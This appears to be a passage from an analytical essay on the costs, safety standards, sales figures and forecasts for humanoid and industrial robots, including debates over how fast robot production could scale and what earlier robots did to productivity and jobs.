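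Falling prices hurt early buyers. Yangcheng Evening News reports that older research humanoids, which cost 300,000 to 800,000 yuan within the past few years, now resell for 30,000 to 60,000. An owner who paid 300,000 yuan, used the robot for 4,000 hours and sold it for 30,000 would have lost about $10 per hour of use, before any repairs. A buyer who expects prices to keep falling has a good reason to wait or rent. Renting a robot for a day cost up to 10,000 yuan in 2025, but 800 to 1,500 in May 2026.

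A different problem for home robots is that they stand idle most of the day. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) lists 1X's home humanoid, NEO, at $20,000, or $499 a month to rent. If, for illustration, NEO worked two hours a day at a quarter of human speed, the rent would come to about $8 per hour of operation. Housework that takes a person an hour would then cost about $33, which is more than many cleaners charge. Some families would still pay extra to have the work done while they are out.

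### Wear, batteries and magnets

Agility assumes that its Digit robots last five years, but there is little evidence for this. In 2025 the company wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, most of which is robots at customers' sites. The filing doesn't specify which equipment lost value, but Sankar suspects that older Digits were retired early. A robot working 20 hours a day for five years would run for 36,500 hours. All the Digits deployed so far have together logged about 65,000 hours, less than two robots would log over that lifespan.

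Battery life limits the hours too. Figure's robots at BMW take turns charging, so a post that runs all day needs more than one robot. The new Digit runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It could therefore work almost 22 hours a day, but even 20 hours a day would take about 13 charges, or nearly 5,000 a year. Ordinary lithium-ion cells wear out after a few thousand charges at most, so Digit's will need regular replacement unless they are unusually durable.

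A humanoid has dozens of motors, and compact, powerful motors need strong magnets made with rare-earth metals. China makes about nine tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and Elon Musk told investors that month that the rule had affected production of Tesla's humanoid. Unitree, a Chinese company, can buy magnets domestically, but a late licence can stop an American maker's production line.

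### Fitting the robot into the workplace

The formula leaves out the cost of installing the robot. Agility's $25,000 deployment fee, spread over 12,000 hours, would add $2 an hour to the cost of the illustrative robot, or $3.50 after dividing by its speed. If a customer moved the robot to a new job every year and paid the fee each time, the added cost would be six times as high. Machine learning has cut installation costs more clearly than any other cost. Almond, for example, taught its robot a new job in four days.

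Much of the work of installing a robot is unrelated to its skill, such as connecting it to the warehouse's software. The robot has to receive orders from that software and report each bin it moves, and every company's software is different. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told Fortune (2024) that making the robot work with a customer's computer systems was part of the job, alongside getting it to walk. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) describes BMW's trials as depending on data, interfaces and the design of the company's IT systems.

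Floor space also costs money, and earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot had to work behind barriers. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass pen. If those dimensions are in feet, the pens would cover 30,000 square feet.

### Which vision tasks were worth automating in 2024

The best-known attempt to measure how far such fixed costs hold back automation concerns computer vision, not robots. Earlier studies had asked which tasks AI could in principle do. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked which ones a firm would save money by automating. They went about it in four steps:

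1. They searched the US government's database of occupations and found 420 tasks that a vision system could do, such as checking products for damage.
2. They surveyed people who knew each task about how accurate a worker has to be and what it would cost to collect more examples.
3. They estimated the cost of a system with that accuracy. Engineering came to $1,765,000 to build it and $242,840 a year to maintain it, with data and computing on top, over a five-year life.
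4. They compared this with what each firm pays people to do the task.

One example is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. Engineering the system alone costs the equivalent of about $630,000 a year, so it would have to serve dozens of such bakeries to pay for itself.

One study estimated that vision tasks made up 1.6% of US business pay, and that only 23% of that money went to tasks worth automating. Even assuming free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose only to 49%, because most firms spend too little on any one task. It reached 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole economy, but the researchers doubted this would happen soon. The cost figures are rough because the engineering estimate came from one project, which predicted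 time series instead of analysing images. But even cutting that estimate to a fifth left the share at no more than 33%.

Much of the group has since refined the model. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let a firm choose how accurate to make its system and leave the rest of the work to people. The last few points of accuracy cost the most, so the cheapest choice is often to stop short of full automation. They find that about 11% of vision-task work, measured by pay, is worth automating for a single firm, most of it partially. The two models count savings differently, so this figure doesn't mean that automation became less attractive after 2024. A packing robot with a remote operator on call is partial automation of the same kind.

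General models have lowered the costs that Svanberg and colleagues measured. A small network can now find most ordinary objects from a typed name, with no new training, so the data cost for those objects is close to zero. Language models that write robot programs also reduce the engineering work. Developers can rent a robot policy over the internet, which spreads the cost of training it over many customers and moves towards the 88% case. In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues expected specialised systems to survive because progress in general models might slow and because companies would not share their data. Progress has not slowed, but the data argument has held up better. Systems still do badly at finding shiny, nearly identical industrial parts they haven't trained on, and a general model's training data is least likely to include a manufacturer's own parts.

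Sharing a trained model saves less money in robotics than in computer vision. A trained vision system can serve another customer for little more than the cost of computing time, whereas each additional robot needs its own motors, batteries and hands. A shared policy can cut the cost of teaching and supervising all the robots, but $P/H$ and $m$ must still be paid for each one.

### Robots that fall over when switched off

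A humanoid collapses without power, so Digit's emergency stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The computer, sensors and motors must all keep working until then, so engineers have to prove the reliability of much more of the machine.

Agility says the newest Digit can work near people without barriers. It uses extra sensors to detect them and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which it dropped to its knees when a person came round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but it isn't working, so a busy aisle could slow it a lot. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels, which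 gives a customer with flat floors a reason to choose wheels.

No finished international standard covers robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill the gap, but in mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, with further rounds of comments and votes to come. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public, and it leaves the safety of complete installations to a second part that ISO has yet to develop. Manufacturers can build these robots before the standard is finished, but a factory's safety officer has no agreed test to check them against. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also finds that standards lag behind the technology. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a release from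 the International Federation of Robotics, lists safety standards among the main obstacles for humanoids, along with training and maintenance costs and a weak business case.

China is moving faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily, they advise a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half strolling pace. They also say a robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects, and at least 85% for soft or fragile ones. E Lei, who led the drafting of the section on movement, calls the figures a floor. At a packing station that handles 165 items an hour, a robot that only just met the 90% figure would fail about 16 times every hour, so meeting the standard does not by itself make a robot worth buying. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)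 reports that the industry ministry has also proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety.

A speed limit raises the cost of a robot's work. If the illustrative robot spends half its time walking at one metre per second and has to slow to 0.5 because people work nearby, each job takes one and a half times as long. Its working speed drops from 60% of a person's to 40%, and the cost of a worker-equivalent hour rises from $14 to $21. That increase cancels nearly all the savings from having one supervisor for every twenty robots instead of every five.

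Home robots fall under a separate 2014 standard for service robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2024) is a draft revision, and the final version was still unpublished in spring 2026. Factories can train their staff, mark out walkways and keep visitors away, but a household with a toddler can do none of these reliably. Diez told Claims Journal that robots will reach the home through industry.

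## How fast robots are spreading

Factories have bought robots in large numbers for decades. They had 5 million in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' latest count, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that factories installed 603,000 robots that year, up 11%. China installed 59% of them, while several older markets shrank.

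| Market | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 603,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

Nearly all the growth was in China. The world installed about 61,000 more robots than in 2024, and China accounted for almost 60,000 of that increase. The rest of the world installed about 249,000, up from 247,000.

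A stock that grows 9% a year doubles in about eight years ($\ln 2/\ln 1.09 \approx 8$). The number of robots in use has recently grown slightly faster, by an average of at least 10.4% a year, since 5 million is more than double the figure of seven years earlier. Yearly installations rose from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, or 9% a year. Some of the robots sold each year only replace old ones. The stock grew by roughly 410,000 in 2025, so about 190,000 robots must have gone out of use that year.

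The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is steady growth of about 7% a year, a little slower than in the past decade. At that rate, installations would double in ten years. The federation represents robot makers, among others, and its president is a vice president at Teradyne Robotics, so it has little reason to guess low.

### How much of the growth comes from learning

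The published figures do not separate robots that run learned policies from robots that replay saved positions, so the share running learned policies has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Most of that evidence points to ordinary factory investment. According to Popa, Chinese carmakers installed 78,900 robots in 2025, up 38%, and metal and machinery firms installed 78,700, up 44%. Together, those two industries installed about 46,000 more robots than in 2024, over three quarters of China's net increase. Electronics makers installed the most, 96,400. All three industries mostly handle rigid, identical parts, which are well suited to fixtures.

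Learned policies don't seem to have driven the boom, because they should have raised sales in industries that handle soft or irregular goods. In China, sales fell by 37% in food and drink and by 92% in textiles. A single year can mislead, though. Food and drink sales had jumped 86% in 2024, so even after the fall they were about 17% above their 2023 level. Installations also barely grew outside China, although learned policies are on sale there too.

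The federation's president credits China's national robotics strategy, which began ten years ago. The federation also says that AI, machine vision and easier programming help lower the cost of installing robots, and lists them alongside ageing populations and companies moving production closer to home. It doesn't quantify any of these factors.

Machine learning probably explains little of the 2025 increase. That is weak evidence about later years, since Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers only in October 2026. Four-legged robots, which became good at walking before anyone could teach an arm to insert a plug reliably, are better evidence that learning can raise sales. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a second study for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly output has been doubling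 since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |

Customers use four-legged robots for inspection, security and surveillance, which don't require a hand. Price mattered at least as much to sales as skill, although nobody has separated the two effects. Chinese makers, led by Unitree, undercut Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. But the robots also had to handle stairs without falling to sell for patrols.

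### Service robots and 7,000 humanoids

The federation counts robots outside factories separately. Companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, according to its release on LiveNews.co.nz. Nearly half of them (117,500) carry goods around warehouses and other sites. Guide and telepresence robots for hospitality came next, followed by floor cleaners. These robots mainly need to move around without hitting anything. The numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and the federation strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

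Consumer robots sold far more, at 34.2 million, up 37%. Most do household jobs such as vacuuming. Despite the large sales, iRobot, which makes the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026).

The federation counted about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids (those taller than 140 cm) in 2025, less than 1% of the roughly 850,000 factory and professional service robots sold. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, puts shipments at about 15,000, nearly 90% of them by Chinese companies. The federation leaves out consumer and military models, which probably explains much of the gap.

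Many of these humanoids were not doing productive work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that many were bought by research institutions and by companies recording training data for AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant. The research institutions and data-collecting companies may not buy more, because a laboratory needs only a few robots and a company will stop collecting data if the data doesn't produce a useful policy.

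The federation says most humanoids in use do specialised jobs and often need a person to steer them remotely. It says they need easier programming and more robust manipulation before they become everyday tools, and it lists safety standards, running costs and the weak business case as other obstacles.

### Forecasts from people with something to sell

Forecasts for humanoids are much larger than actual sales. Most come from companies that make robots or the chips inside them, or from banks, which can earn fees when such companies raise money. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports figures from AgiBot, a Shanghai company that had made 15,000 humanoids by June 2026. Reuters gives Bank of America's estimate, TechSpot Musk's, and *Media Monitor* Morgan Stanley's.

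| Forecaster | Interest | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | makes humanoids | 40,000 to 50,000 of its own robots shipped in 2026 |
| Bank of America | investment bank | 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, 1.2 million in 2030 |
| Elon Musk | runs Tesla, which makes the Optimus humanoid | Tesla could make a million Optimus robots a year by 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley | investment bank | nearly 1 billion humanoids by 2050 |

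If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, the 16,000 robots of 2025 would become 64,000 in 2026 and about 16 million in 2030. Bank of America forecasts more than that for 2026 but less than a tenth of it for 2030, which implies growth of about 90% a year between the two dates. Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling because it starts from a very small number and most purchases are for research or marketing.

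Past forecasts have been poor. Musk claimed about 5,000 Optimus robots would be ready by the end of 2025, according to Notebookcheck. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* adds that he had promised Optimus robots in Tesla's car factories by 2025 and production for other companies by 2026. In January 2026 Musk said only some of the robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories. He now suggests public sales could begin by the end of 2027. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also said in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability that year. In September Figure's robots completed 56% of three household chores.

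Missed dates are evidence of poor forecasting or salesmanship, but they don't show that the robots will never arrive. Some people in the industry are more careful. TechSpot quotes Nicolaus Radford, whose company Persona AI is building a welding robot for a shipyard, urging realistic timelines and saying that help in the home is far beyond current robots. Agility Robotics listed on the stock market in November 2026, and Black (2026) points out in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that investors will now get quarterly figures on demand for its robots.

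### What could make expansion fast

One argument for rapid growth is that general models and human video lower the cost of starting a robot on a new job, so many more jobs become worth automating. AgiBot reports that its first factory workstation took about four months to go live and later copies took one to two weeks. Copying a workstation is easier than teaching a robot a new job, so Almond's four days for a deburring task is the more relevant example.

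Investors are paying for this possibility. Physical Intelligence is in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, nearly double its previous one, according to Dina (2026), *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A rival, Skild AI, was valued at $14 billion in January and says its annualized revenue has passed $100 million. The money buys data, robots and engineers, which makes progress more likely, but the amounts reflect what investors hope for. Physical Intelligence wrote in October that construction, surgery or warehouse automation would each take an entire company. If so, a general model reduces the work on each job but leaves much of it to be done.

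Denain and Rivière ask how quickly factories could make robots if robots became good enough to do most manual jobs. They look at wartime production, where demand jumped suddenly. American fighter output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year once it began. Growth in tank output rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year. Synthetic rubber went from no growth to 4.65-fold a year, but building that industry still took four years.

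They also looked for parts that would run short. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. They estimate that a humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, so the supply of either type limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other uses. That is about 30 times the 2025 output. Tesla's hands have about 50 motor units each, and if other makers copied them, the number of gearboxes per robot could triple.

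New factories take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids could be made per year three years after a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Bank of America's figure of 1.2 million for 2030 is therefore physically possible, but it is uncertain whether the robots will be useful enough for anyone to want that many.

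Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, makes a much bolder forecast. He estimates that a robot now costs about $100,000 and assumes that the cost falls 20% with each doubling of output. That rate is mid-range for other industries and close to the 24% that Agility is aiming for. A thousandfold rise in output is about ten doublings, so the price would fall to around $11,000 ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). Todd expects demand for a billion robots a year and thinks converted car factories might supply it within five years.

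To go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, output would have to grow tenfold every year. None of the wartime industries grew half that fast. Starting from the 200,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière imagine for late 2027, output would still have to grow 5.5-fold a year for five years to reach a billion.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that robots speed up their own production. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, bases an argument on it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Such an AI could do every remote job, including those that require control and spatial reasoning, and Binder concludes that it could also operate robots. Because factories can make robots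 as they make other machines, Binder argues, the workforce would no longer limit production.

A simplified economy with one kind of machine shows why this matters. Let machines worth $K$ make new goods worth $aK$ each year, let $s$ be the share of those goods that goes into more machines, and let a share $\delta$ of the machines wear out. The stock then grows at the rate

$$g = s\,a - \delta .$$

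With the made-up values $a=0.8$ and $\delta=0.1$, an economy that uses a fifth of its output for new machines grows 6% a year and doubles in about 12 years. If it put all its output into new machines, it would grow at 70% and double in a year. Today's economy can't do this because the extra machines would have no workers and $a$ would collapse, but with robot workers $a$ would stay the same.

Binder bases the calculation on 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. With everything automated and all output reinvested, physical output would double roughly once a year, or in under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of the total. Growth would be slower at first. Electricity generation, for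 instance, would take about four years to double and then two years to double again.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, reached a similar figure in its 2025 essay on the "industrial explosion". It expected AI systems to direct human workers at first, then robot factories to take over and copy themselves about once a year.

Both calculations assume that AI can do all the work, and neither predicts when it will. Binder considers both 2030 and 2050 possible dates for AGI. The doubtful assumption is that AI able to do every remote job would lead to robots able to do every physical one. Binder argues that hardware is not the obstacle, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* disagrees and thinks that the humanoids now on sale are much worse than people at handling objects.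 The evidence so far is mixed. AI systems now prove theorems that had been open for decades, but a robot arm at the Toyota Research Institute failed half of its attempts to insert a plug, even with the best sensors there. However, today's AI is not yet AGI in Binder's sense, and the arm's policy was trained on a small number of demonstrations.

Slow robots could still be worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. Epoch AI finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, which lengthens that to between four and fourteen months. Many owners would accept that if the robot could do the job without help.

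Binder argues that if robots could do nearly all the work, workers freed from the automated tasks could do the rest. If people must still do a share $h$ of the work, output can grow by a factor of about $1/h$ before workers run out. Output could therefore grow about twentyfold if people must do 5% of the work, but could at most double if they must do half.

Robots are also unlikely to speed up their own production much in the first years. Denain and Rivière estimate that assembly plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, though Agility's staffing plans for its own factory imply more. Any large country could find that many workers. The main delays come from building factories and making gearboxes, so robots would have to do that work to remove them.

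### What could make it slow

Robot arms have spread slowly. Factories began using them in the 1960s, and by the 1990s makers were selling them in very large numbers. Sales then levelled off for years, until China's factories started buying in the 2010s. After six decades the world has 5 million. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that this pace is normal. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and the technologies that reshaped the world economy did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use.

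Self-driving cars are Brooks's main example of how fast robots spread. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. In 2007 a DARPA race through a mock city persuaded many people that such cars were practical. Brooks first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026, 39 years after the talk, Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

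The cars also need more human help than passengers notice. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The power cut shows a weakness in the plan to have one operator look after many robots, because robots that share a policy and a street tend to get stuck at the same time. The company needs enough operators for its worst hour, or has to let the robots stop.

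Self-driving cars are an imperfect comparison for other robots, because a car that makes a mistake at speed can kill someone. Waymo therefore had to be extremely reliable before it could carry its first passenger. When a robot drops a parcel, it loses a few seconds, so its owner can start with 95% reliability and a person on call. That should make the first sales easier, though how often the robots need help still limits how many one person can supervise. The robot vacuum is perhaps a fairer comparison, since it is cheap and its mistakes do little harm. The Roomba went on sale in 2002, and yearly sales of household robots reached the tens of millions about two decades later, which is close to Brooks's estimate.

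Binder answers that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and a few extra years make little difference when nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. AI workers would also spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars, because employers could give them existing jobs. Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Regulation could slow adoption, but countries that allowed the robots would get rich and put pressure on the others.

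That reply works better for software than for robots, and it depends on the delay being a few years. A reader of Brooks's essay suggested that adoption now takes perhaps ten years instead of 20 to 50, and Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. Brooks dismisses the suggestion too quickly, because the essay's examples all spread slowly and it leaves out technologies that spread fast. In the scorecard, Brooks calls SpaceX's growth in rocket launches, 38% a year for eight years, very high for any complex technology. Output of four-legged robots has been growing by about 130% a year, although only since 2022 and from a few thousand units.

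Brooks's record gives some reason to take his predictions seriously. In 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. By his own scoring, they held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. He now predicts that the dexterity of working humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

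The article in MIT Technology Review reached a similar view from interviews. According to *Media Monitor*, it found that today's best robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in January that no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics does not believe more data will be enough and expects it to take ten years for robots to do useful work in homes. His doubts carry some weight because Agility sells humanoids, but it sells them to warehouses and has little to lose if home robots come late.

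The claim about training data is too strong. Figure's robots completed 56% of their attempts in new places, and Xiaomi's completed 75%. Robots that fail a quarter to a half of the time are still far from being worth their cost in a home, so Hurst's ten-year estimate may be right for a different reason.

### What earlier robots did to output and jobs

In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, when the number of industrial robots per hour of work more than doubled. Industries that added more robots had faster productivity growth. Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. They found no significant fall in total employment, though the share of low-skilled workers fell.

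*Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, some of which depended heavily on industries that were adopting robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%. The two studies can both be right, because robots can make goods cheaper for the whole country while people near the factory lose their jobs.

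If new robots had the same effects as old ones, growth of 7% a year in installations would add a few tenths of a percentage point to yearly productivity growth. That would be a large gain for one technology, but far less than a yearly doubling of output. Both studies measured arms that repeated programmed movements, often in car plants, when robots were few compared with workers. We can't predict from the effect of one more welding arm on a town what will happen when robots can also clean hotels, stock shelves and build other robots. Binder makes the same objection to a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1% to US output over a decade, because the estimate assumes that AI stays at roughly its 2023 abilities.

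The old estimates could also be too high for the robots on sale today. A welding arm is faster and more accurate than the worker it replaces, while most humanoids are slower and need a person on call. A robot that folds towels at home replaces unpaid work, which productivity and employment statistics exclude.
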